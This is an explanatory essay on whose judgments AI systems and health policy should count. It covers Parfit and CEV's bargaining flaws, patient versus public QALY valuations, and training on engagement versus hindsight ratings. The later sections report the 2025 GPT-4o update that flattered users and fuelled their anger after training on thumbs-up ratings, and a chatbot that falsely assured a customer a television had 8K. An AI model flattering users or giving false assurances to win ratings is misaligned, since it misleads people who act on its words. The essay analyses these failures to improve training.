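Dworkin was concerned with fairness, while the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked which satisfied desires make a person's own life go better. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel for her and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and years later doctors cure her without your knowing. If your life goes better whenever something you want happens, then her cure made it go better. Parfit found this implausible, since the cure was good for the stranger but changed nothing in your life.

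His example supports restriction as a way of measuring welfare. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, one of whom has a thousand online followers who want her to live. If the hospital counted each follower's satisfied wish as a benefit, she would get the dose because she was popular. The double counting is more clearly unfair here than in the swimming pool example, because the other patient could die for being less popular.

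But Parfit's case doesn't show that a doctor should ignore your wish for the stranger's recovery. You wanted her to recover because you saw, correctly, that her life mattered. Ignoring your wish changes little if the doctor already counts her own wish to live, but if nobody does, yours may be all that protects her. Ignoring preferences about other people's lives is therefore much easier to defend when a system counts everyone whose life is at stake.

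### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some of the most ambitious proposals for AI count external preferences along with personal ones. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence with this target would do what living humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only where these idealized wishes agreed. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a runaway machine, but people would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

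Like division, CEV keeps people's values and corrects their beliefs. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade because he would ask for it if he could see inside. But CEV also accounts for how a person's values might change if they thought longer and knew themselves better.

The parliamentary version of CEV settles disagreements between idealized people by adapting a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each human gets a delegate, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. A delegate can give way on matters that the person hardly cares about in return for more influence on the ones that matter most to them. In Arbital's example, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able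 to prevent it.

The delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote and each of them had a chance of imposing their choice on everyone. Otherwise a united majority of 51% could ignore the other 49%, or even hurt them for trivial satisfaction.

### Why threats pay

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the lottery gives power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence could devise. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer. To avoid even a small chance of it, the other delegates agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so better representation would not solve the problem.

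In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky puts numbers on the argument. Suppose that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Let Heaven be worth 1 and getting nothing be worth 0, and suppose the remaining 99% all vote for Heaven. If they make no deal with the 1%, each of them can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give the whole future to the 1% in return for not being hurt. The threat becomes more powerful as the harm becomes worse:

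| What the 1% would do to everyone else | Value to them | Expected value for the 99% without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them with nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Make their lives as bad as Heaven is good | −1 | 0.98 |
| Create Hell | −100 | −0.01 |
| Create a Hell ten times worse | −1,000 | −9.01 |

People who only want everything for themselves can hold out for about 1% of the future, while people who want the worst Hell can demand all of it and still make the others suffer.

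People who aren't open sadists can also have this advantage. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists who sound exactly alike. One wants animals to stop suffering. The other assumes that everyone would protect animals if they knew the facts. When he learns that many well-informed people would still eat meat, he wants them punished. The second activist would have far more power in the parliament.

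### A say over preferences about oneself

To prevent this, Cederborg suggests that the AI count a preference about someone only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use the threat of punishment to bargain. The rule is milder than restriction because the AI would still count compassionate preferences. In the community of 100, the AI would ignore the majority's dislike of the ritual unless they disliked it for the ten people's own good.

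He thinks any safe target needs a protection of this kind, though the protection alone would not make a target safe. He also argues that it is incompatible with building an AI that does what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. They disagree about nothing else. An AI that carried out the group's wishes would change Dave, but one that gave him a say over preferences about himself would not.

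Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's criticism and called it more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. But abandoning the lottery still leaves external preferences in the total. Arbital also describes a fallback in case most people, even after idealization, would want a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. If the project's contributors would reject that result, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. This is close to Harsanyi's idea of excluding the hostile part of a personality.

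Others defended the parliament or tried to repair it. One reader replied that human preferences are bounded, which limits how bad a punishment can be, so the worst threat would be hardly worse than the compromise. That would limit how much the fanatics could extort, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them. If they make up 1% of the population, they can take everything if Hell is 99 times as bad as Heaven is good, and if they make up 0.1%, Hell would have to be 999 times as bad.

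Another suggestion was to allow only outcomes that nobody considers worse than having no superintelligence. Heretics could then veto their own punishment. Cederborg answered that two people would be enough to block every outcome: a fanatic who thinks an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, and a heretic who refuses to be punished. A reader thought the fanatic might give up this view after learning more. Most fanatics may do so, but a single one among billions of people who kept the view would be enough. The AI would then do nothing, which is much better than extortion but makes it useless.

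Some readers also thought developers were far more likely to build AI that follows instructions than AI that pursues anything like CEV. Cederborg replied that people might use the first kind to build the second. Arbital's plan does begin with a more limited AI.

The rule itself has two weaknesses. The first is that an inquisitor who sincerely believes torture will save Steve's soul is concerned for Steve's well-being, so his preference would count unless the AI also corrected his belief. The second is that relying on Steve's approval can protect the wrong person. If Steve is violent, his wife will want the police to keep him away, and he won't approve. The AI could treat her wish as a preference about her own safety, but it would then need to know which wishes are really about a person's own life.

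### Where a person's own life ends

Parfit considered the same boundary in the case of an exile who will never hear from his children again. Suppose his children's lives go badly without his knowing. His wish for them to flourish, which is about their lives, has failed even if the cause is bad luck. If the cause is how he raised them, his wish to be a good parent has failed too, and that wish is about his own life. Parents are unlikely to separate the two wishes when they tell an AI system what they want.

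Chang points out that if the goods a person enjoys are defined broadly enough to include the satisfaction of an external preference, every external preference becomes personal and the distinction disappears. He suggests that Dworkin may need to limit these goods to sensory or physical experiences. But that would leave out many parents' strongest wish about their own lives, which is to raise their children well.

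A preference about one's own life can also depend on other people's prejudice. A homeowner who isn't prejudiced himself may not want a minority family next door because prejudiced buyers would then pay less for his house. He cares only about his own money, so his preference would count in full under restriction.

Pollution shows a different problem. A man who heats his house with a smoky stove wants cheap heat, which is a preference about his own life even though the smoke drifts next door. Restriction counts his preference and any complaints his neighbors make about their own coughing, but not what a doctor across town knows, which is that the smoke is giving the neighbors' children asthma. If the parents haven't made the connection, they won't complain about the stove. An AI system that corrected their beliefs would find that they do object, so restriction must be combined with some division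 even to protect people's own lives.

### Animals and people not yet born

The parents can object once they know about the smoke, but some people affected by a decision never can. Suppose a town can save money by burying its waste in drums that will start leaking in 150 years. If the town counts only the personal preferences of people alive today, it will find that everyone favors the cheap drums.

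A defender of restriction can reply that future people and caged hens have lives of their own, so an AI system should count their interests directly. This is a good reply, but someone must decide that hens count, how much they count, and what is good for them. Those decisions are moral views about other lives, so a system that has discarded all such views cannot make them.

CEV consults only living humans, so it relies on their preferences about others' lives to protect animals. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. The developers might be wrong that mammals matter morally, idealized animals might want very strange things, and animals will not withdraw political support if they are excluded. People who care about animals are instead supposed to use some of their own influence to protect them. If CEV counted only people's preferences about their own lives, animals would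 lose this protection. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that preferences about the wider world are the really important ones from an altruistic point of view, though they inevitably compete for resources.

Cederborg's rule would still let people speak up for animals and future generations. But it gives a say only to the people the AI consults, so it would not stop them from harming anyone else.

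### Moral views and uninformed beliefs

People can make sound moral judgments about distant lives they know little about. An eighteenth-century Briton who had never seen a sugar plantation could be wrong about how plantations worked and still be right that slavery was an outrage. Better information would probably have strengthened her view. Her example counts against defending restriction on the grounds that people know too little about distant lives for their opinions to be worth much.

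People also sometimes hold moral views about others firmly. Converse's most stable policy answers included those on school desegregation and fair treatment of Black workers, even though most of the people interviewed were white. Such answers can still depend on factual beliefs. Someone may oppose foreign aid because he thinks none of it reaches the poor, or because he thinks his country owes foreigners nothing. An AI system could find out which by asking whether he would still oppose aid if most of it reached the poor.

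A filter for external preferences and a filter for ignorance therefore keep different things:

| Judgment | Filter for external preferences | Filter for ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants a vitamin because he wrongly thinks it will cure his insomnia | Keeps it | Corrects the belief |
| A voter opposes foreign aid because he wrongly thinks none of it reaches the poor | Drops it | Corrects the belief |
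| A well-informed woman wants children in poor countries to get vaccines | Drops it | Keeps it |
| A man wants a minority family to leave his street and has no facts wrong | Drops it | Keeps it |

Neither filter keeps the woman's compassion while dropping the man's hostility. Separating the two requires a moral judgment like Harsanyi's or Cederborg's, and developers who make one should say so instead of presenting it as a correction of mistakes.

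An AI system can count only people's preferences about their own lives when it measures how well those lives are going, since the stranger's cure didn't improve your life. When it decides whose lives to consider and how to protect them, it should also count informed moral views about others, but exclude wishes to harm people for the sake of harming them. The resident's worry about the schoolchildren shouldn't lower the system's estimate of how good the road would be for her, but it is a good reason to forecast traffic outside the school and ask the children's parents what they think.

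## Patients' judgments or the public's in health policy

Health officials already have to choose between the judgments of people who live with a condition and those of people who imagine it. No public health service can pay for every treatment, so officials must compare, for example, a drug that gives cancer patients another year with one that relieves migraine. To do this, they need a number for how bad each illness is. Officials in England get the number from a survey of the general public, while officials in Sweden prefer the judgments of people who have the illness.

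### Putting a number on an illness

The usual measure of a treatment's benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how good their health is. Each state of health has a value q, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Living t years in that state is worth

QALYs = q × t

so two years at 0.5 are worth as much as one year in full health. Officials divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, and favor treatments with a low cost per QALY.

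To find q, researchers first need a description of the patient's health. Patients usually give it on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers to each question, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible health states, and the newer one offers five, which makes 3,125.

Somebody then has to value those states. Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness to Value Health*, explains the two main methods:

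- In a *time trade-off*, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in the state. If seven healthy years are as good as ten years with the condition, its value is 7/10 = 0.7.
- In a *standard gamble*, people choose between living in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If they can't decide when the chance of success is 70%, the value is again 0.7.

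The two methods can give different values for the same health state, even when the same person answers both. If that person hates risk, they will accept the gamble only if success is very likely, which gives the state a high value. If they care little about the distant future, they will readily give up later years, which gives it a low value.

Patients can also rate their own health on a line from 0 (the worst health they can imagine) to 100 (the best), as *Experience-based health state valuation using the EQ VAS* describes. This is easier, but the line has no point for being dead, so a rating of 40 doesn't mean a QALY value of 0.4 without further assumptions.

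### Prolonging a life or curing an illness

Suppose patients value life with a hypothetical condition at 0.7 and the public values it at 0.5. One treatment gives patients ten more years of life with the condition. Another cures the condition for ten years that patients would have lived anyway.

| QALYs gained | Patients' value (0.7) | Public's value (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years with the condition | 7 | 5 |
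| Ten years cured of the condition | 3 | 5 |

If each treatment costs £100,000, both cost £20,000 per QALY on the public's values. On the patients' values, prolonging life costs about £14,000 per QALY and the cure about £33,000. Using patients' values therefore strengthens the case for prolonging their lives and weakens the case for curing them. The two gains always add up to ten QALYs, since 10q + 10(1 − q) = 10, so any rise in q shifts funding from cures to treatments that prolong life.

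A recent change in England had this effect on real drugs, although both sets of values came from the public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, commissioned a study of how new values for the EQ-5D would have affected 39 of its past decisions. The new values are higher on average. The median changes were:

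| | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that don't extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the last row, the gain falls to 63% of what it was, so if the cost stays the same, the cost per QALY rises by a factor of 1/0.63, or about 1.59. That row is based on only 11 estimates, for treatments of conditions such as migraine and eczema, and most of the gains were already very small. Still, NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose from the change.

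### How far apart patients and the public are

Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it "a near-universal finding" that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D states. The gap varies with the method. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* pooled 30 studies and found that patients' values were higher by 0.05 with the time trade-off, by 0.04 on rating scales and by an insignificant 0.01 with the standard gamble. An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no reliable difference. The gap of 0.2 in the invented example is much wider than these averages.

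The differences are far greater for severe illness. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that the British public valued the worst state on the older EQ-5D, with extreme problems of every kind, at −0.59. A negative value means worse than being dead. Swedish researchers asked more than 45,000 people in the general population to value their own current health, and *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system* gives the resulting time trade-off value for the same state, 0.34. Keeping someone alive in that state for ten years would therefore be worth −5.9 QALYs on the British values and +3.4 on the Swedish ones.

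Differences between the countries may explain part of that gap, and the Swedish figure is an estimate from a statistical model, since people that ill seldom answer surveys. But a survey of 6,611 older Swedes is another sign that the British public set its values too low. In that survey, 1.8% were in health states that the British values put below death, and their answers to other questions suggested that most of them would not have agreed.

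It matters a lot whether people are valuing their own health or an imagined state, which *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* treats as a separate question from whether to ask patients or the public. When researchers asked 157 people with heart disease to value ten described states, the patients' values averaged 0.11 below the public's. In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, 1,700 German and Spanish patients with rheumatism or diabetes chose between described states and gave more importance than the public did to mobility, self-care or usual activities. Having one illness doesn't make someone an authority on every illness, so a system meant to learn from lived experience has to ask people about the state they are in.

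### Fear, adaptation or a different scale

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture to British health economists, that the public's answers mostly measure fear (Kahneman, 2008). He said that a healthy person who tries to value blindness is reporting how much they fear it. The question also draws their attention to blindness and away from the rest of a blind person's day, which invites the focusing illusion.

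If this account is right, the public should exaggerate the harm of losing mobility more than the harm of depression. Kahneman described being paraplegic as a part-time condition, because a paraplegic person laughing at a joke is doing what anyone else does. People don't adapt in this way to depression or chronic pain, which keep drawing their attention.

Dolan tested this with a survey of 1,173 Americans, estimating how much each kind of health problem lowered their life satisfaction and their mood the day before. On scales from 0 to 1, moderate anxiety or depression was associated with a drop of 0.13 in life satisfaction and 0.18 in mood. Moderate mobility problems were associated with a drop of 0.02 in life satisfaction and almost none in mood, and neither effect was statistically significant. The public gives mobility much more weight than that in time trade-off valuations.

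The result for mood partly reflects overlap between the questions, since a person who reports being depressed on one is likely to report feeling sad and worried on another. This objection applies less to life satisfaction, which shows the same pattern. The results for pain fit the theory badly. Chronic pain is supposed to be hard to adapt to, yet moderate pain was associated with drops of only 0.02 and 0.05. Dolan says the effect of pain needs more study. "Moderate pain" may cover both a bad back that hurts all day and a knee that hurts on the stairs.

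Another explanation is that patients and the public use rating scales differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that people who rate a condition also have to decide what the scale means. After a stroke, a woman may have a new idea of what a 1 out of 10 is like, and so give her health a 7 when she would once have given it a 4. Her rating would be higher even if her life were no better than she had feared. This can't easily explain the gap in time trade-offs, in which people answer in years. But those answers depend on a comparison with full health, and someone who has been ill since childhood may not know what full health is like.

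Kahneman describes a study in which Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and their colleagues compared healthy people, former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and people who still had a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. He reports little or no difference in mood between the three groups, but former patients remembered the colostomy as hell. In time trade-offs, former patients judged that a colostomy reduced the value of life by twice as much as current patients did.

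Former patients seem to be the ideal judges because they have lived both with and without the condition. If they are right, current patients are deceiving themselves. Kahneman's alternative explanation is that people judge a state by how it differs from their own, so a colostomy looks like a loss to anyone who doesn't have one, including former patients. The similar moods of current and former patients support him, but the two groups were different people. Patients who expected their colostomy to be reversed may have had a harder time, because they were waiting for their old life to come back instead of getting used to the new one.

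### Whose values governments use

Most countries that have produced values for the newer EQ-5D asked the public. *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?* found 51 studies that produced such values up to May 2025. Of these, 46 surveyed the general population and five surveyed patients with particular conditions.

In England, patients describe their own health, but the values assigned to those descriptions come from the public. The manual quoted in NICE's *Modular update* requires values from a representative sample of the UK population, obtained by a choice-based method such as the time trade-off. Lamb (2026), writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed on August 27, 2026, that it would adopt new values. These come from a survey of 1,200 people and replace values from the early 1990s. NICE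 argues that the population, health care and people's knowledge of health have all changed since then. *The EQ-5D-5L*, NICE's set of answers for the public, explains that the values help show whether a treatment is good value for the taxpayer.

Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers health values from people who have a condition to the average values of a population judging a description of it. According to ISPOR's *Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines* (2020), a directory of national rules, the agency last updated its general guidelines in 2017. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* gives the usual reasons for this approach: health care exists to improve patients' health, and patients understand their own health better than people who can only imagine it.

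Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, extended the Swedish approach to the newer questionnaire. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) has since given Swedish officials an alternative, based on interviews with 785 members of the public about imagined health states.

### Those who know and those who pay

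Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that economists should measure how people experience their health, because what people want or choose is unlikely to show how good or bad that experience is. Asking patients instead of the public only partly solves this problem. A patient doing a time trade-off still has to imagine full health, and her answer depends on more than her illness. A mother of small children, for example, may refuse to give up a single year of life however ill she feels. Dolan would instead ask people how happy or satisfied they are and estimate statistically how much their health contributes.

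Happiness scales create a new problem because they have no zero for being dead, which QALYs need to compare longer lives with better ones. Dolan suggests treating the bottom of the scale as equivalent to death because so few people choose it (1.5% of answers in the British data he used). That assumption would determine how much a year of life is worth in every other state, and it would mean that no life could be worse than death.

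The main argument for using the public's judgments is that taxpayers fund the health service and should decide what it buys. A related argument is that the service is like insurance, which people have to value before they know what will happen to them. And patients, unlike the public, have an interest in exaggerating how bad their illness is.

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles and found 16 arguments for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. They consider the taxpayer argument irrelevant to which values are most accurate. Taxpayers may be entitled to decide how much to spend on blindness, but paying for the service doesn't teach them what blindness is like. The insurance argument has a similar weakness, because a sensible buyer would want to know how people with the condition live. Patients don't seem to exaggerate how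 bad their conditions are, since they tend to give them higher values than the public does, which makes cures look less worthwhile. Helgesson and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that people who have experienced a state are the best source on its value.

The resident's support for the road scheme combined how much she minded her commute with a forecast of traffic. The public's 0.5 combines a view about what matters in life with a forecast of what life with an illness is like, and most of the people who gave that figure have no way to check the forecast. Under division, patients' reports would replace the forecast, and the public would still decide how to share out the money.

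### The widows of Singur

Patients' reports can also be misleading if people have learned to put up with things they should not have to accept. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken a year after the great Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, even though widows were among the most deprived people in that society. Sen concluded that the widows had come to regard poor health as normal, so a government that relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers instead.

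The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he distinguished this from deliberately changing what one wants. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing, just because he can't reach them, so his preference is a poor reason to give them to somebody else. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently weren't angry about their situation until a government program informed them about it, and then they began to demand better.

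Dolan replies that this concern is one-sided. If a health service gives extra priority to people who have adapted, it must give less to those who can't, such as people with severe depression, even though they are suffering more. This is a strong reply when both groups have had the same chances in life, but it doesn't answer Sen, who denies that suffering is all that matters. He thinks that what people are able to do and be also matters, and a widow who has stopped expecting to be healthy is no more able to work or travel than one who complains.

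But Sen's objection doesn't support using the public's values either. Healthy people guess how patients feel rather than measuring what patients can do, and their guesses are least accurate for disabilities that people manage well. If the widows' answers are too cheerful, a medical examination would correct them better than the public's fears would.

Not all adaptation is like the widows', either. Helgesson and colleagues summarize a classification by Paul Menzel and others that includes learning new skills, changing activities, finding new goals, lowering one's expectations and denying how bad things are. A cyclist who loses the use of her legs and takes up wheelchair sport has made her life better. A man who stays indoors and tells himself that he never liked going out has only made his life easier to bear. Both may value their health at 0.7, so the number alone doesn't show which of them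 needs help.

### What to do with a contented answer

Health policy needs to use the same set of values for treatments that prolong life and treatments that cure. Patients would benefit most if their own values were used for the first and the public's for the second, but the totals would be inconsistent. In the invented example, ten more years with the condition would be worth 7 QALYs, and curing it for those years would add another 5, for a total of 12. Yet ten years in full health are worth only 10 QALYs by definition.

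Health policy can separately account for people who have adapted, as a matter of fairness. NICE already multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. One of its tests is how many QALYs patients stand to lose, with the lower multiplier starting at 12 and the higher at 18. However, that test relies on the same health-state values. On a simplified calculation, a person with 30 years to live loses 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 QALYs if her condition is valued at 0.5, and qualifies for the lower multiplier. If it is valued at 0.7, she loses 9 and doesn't qualify. Adapting well would reduce both the measured benefit of curing her and her claim to priority. A rule meant to protect people like the widows would have to use a measure that doesn't change as they adapt, such as whether they can walk, work or get clean water.

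The same applies to an AI system that learns from people's judgments about their own lives. It should trust a patient more than a healthy stranger about what her days are like, but it shouldn't take her contentment as proof that she needs nothing. It can ask what she has given up, tell her what treatment could change, and see whether her judgment stays the same. Nussbaum's villagers changed their minds once they knew they could have clean water. If the patient still prefers her life as it is, she has a strong claim to be left alone.

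Kahneman had once hoped to measure well-being by adding up moments of experience. By the time of his lecture, he thought that daily experience and life satisfaction both mattered, and that no single number could capture the value of a state of health. He wanted officials to collect several measures and take responsibility for the trade-offs themselves. An AI system could likewise report that patients value a condition at 0.7 and the public at 0.5, and show which treatments officials would fund using each figure. It would also have to disclose that the patients' average leaves out people who experienced the worst of the condition, because they died of it or are too ill to answer a survey.

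## Training AI on judgments made after the outcome is known

Patients who rate their own illness have lived with it, but most people who rate an AI system's advice have not yet acted on it. If a system helps the resident with the long commute find an apartment nearer her work, it could learn from the listings she clicks, the rating she gives at the end of the conversation, or what she says after living there for six months. By then she will have driven the new route in winter and met the neighbors. But that later judgment is harder to collect than a click and comes too late to help her choose.

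### What clicks leave out

Social media companies learn mainly from engagement, which is what users do with the posts they see. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

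Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers angrier (0.27), though also a little happier (0.12). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, people's behavior conflicted with their judgments.

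*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen. Behavior shows what people choose among the options they notice, which may be quite different from what they would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For example, a woman who reads a furious argument about a politician may underestimate how an hour of it will affect her evening, or she may know and keep reading anyway.

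Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built a recommender around the problem of self-control. In their model, each item has an enrichment u, which is the value the user gets from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the item with the highest score on

c · u + (1 − c) · v

and, after consuming an item, rate it according to

f · u + (1 − f) · v

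The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1, and f is larger than c because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Here are three invented items for a user whose c is 0.25 and whose f is 0.75:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

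A system that learned from her clicks would recommend cat videos, and one that learned from her ratings would recommend the documentary. Both could be mistakes, because she can also close the app. If she would otherwise gamble online (enrichment 1, temptation 6), gambling has a choice score of 4.75, so she would ignore the documentary and gamble. The science show would keep her from gambling and give her an enrichment of 6. But if she would otherwise study for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 3), studying has a choice score of 4.5, and she would watch the show instead of doing something better for her. The system should then recommend nothing, or recommend the documentary, which she will ignore in order to study.

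Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend whichever item gives the user the most expected enrichment, allowing for what she would do otherwise. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at the moment. In simulations, the strategy beat recommenders that used only clicks or only ratings, even when it had to estimate the values. One simulation used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to invent the clicks, and they treated the estimated temptations as the true ones. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but nobody has yet tested it on real users who might gamble instead.

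People's ratings of what they want to see in their own feeds can also depend partly on whom they dislike. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties between tweets that a user had rated equally by favoring the one less hostile to opponents, the feed contained much less hostile content and didn't show people more of their own side.

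### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbot developers can ask for a rating as soon as the user has read the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model at the time, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It did not measure how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from changes to the model's memory or training data.

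Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery can improve all of these. A larger test would only have made the company more confident. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how users change what they ask in response to the answers they get, so a model can also raise its average rating by attracting easier requests. If a flattering chatbot encourages people to share more poems and ask fewer tax questions, its ratings could rise even if its responses to both are no better.

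A woman may give a thumbs-up to an AI's praise for her business plan, leave her job, and find out a year later that the plan doesn't work. By then, her thumbs-up has already been used in training.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, it added in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, not just whether they like an answer when they read it. OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits measure behavior over a longer period than clicks, but they have the same weakness. The woman with the business plan may come back every day because the chatbot helps her or because nobody else praises her so much.

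### How hindsight simulation works

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters simulated consequences before asking for their rating. The method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses simulations because waiting for real consequences would be slow and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical.

The theory compares two estimates of how much good an AI system's advice does:

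Foresight value = Σₛ b(s) · EU(s)

Hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · EU(s)

Here s ranges over the ways the world might be, and EU(s) is how well things are expected to go for the user in each case, given what she will do. Both formulas use the user's own tastes, but they use different probabilities. In the foresight value, b(s) is what the user believes after the conversation, so the AI can change it by what it tells her. In the hindsight value, P(s) comes from a world model, a separate predictor of what will happen.

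In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The shop's chatbot has data on three televisions. Set A has 8K and costs $1,860, set B has no stated resolution and costs $1,010, and set C has 8K and costs $1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose it.

Suppose B is worth +1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If she first thinks the two are equally likely, the foresight value of buying B is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the chatbot's assurance raises her estimate of the chance of 8K to 95%, the foresight value becomes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and she leaves delighted. But if the set has only 4K, the hindsight value is −1 whatever the chatbot told her. Training on her immediate rating therefore rewards the false assurance, which training on her hindsight rating would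 punish.

Training then proceeds in five steps:

1. A language model plays a customer with a particular requirement. It talks to the chatbots of two shops, which can see a table of the products' features that the customer cannot.
2. The simulated customer decides in each case which product to buy, if any.
3. The world model, also a language model, supplies the outcome. In *partial hindsight*, the customer learns about the product it bought. In *oracle hindsight*, it gets the full information about all the products.
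4. The simulated customer says which shop gave the better service.
5. The researchers use many such comparisons to fine-tune the chatbot.

They carried out the last step in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, as ordinary RLHF does. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the customer prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

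The chatbot learns to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot without a reward model, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones than they were in the original version. In both methods, the comparisons between responses supply the hindsight, so a developer could add it to an existing training process without changing the rest.

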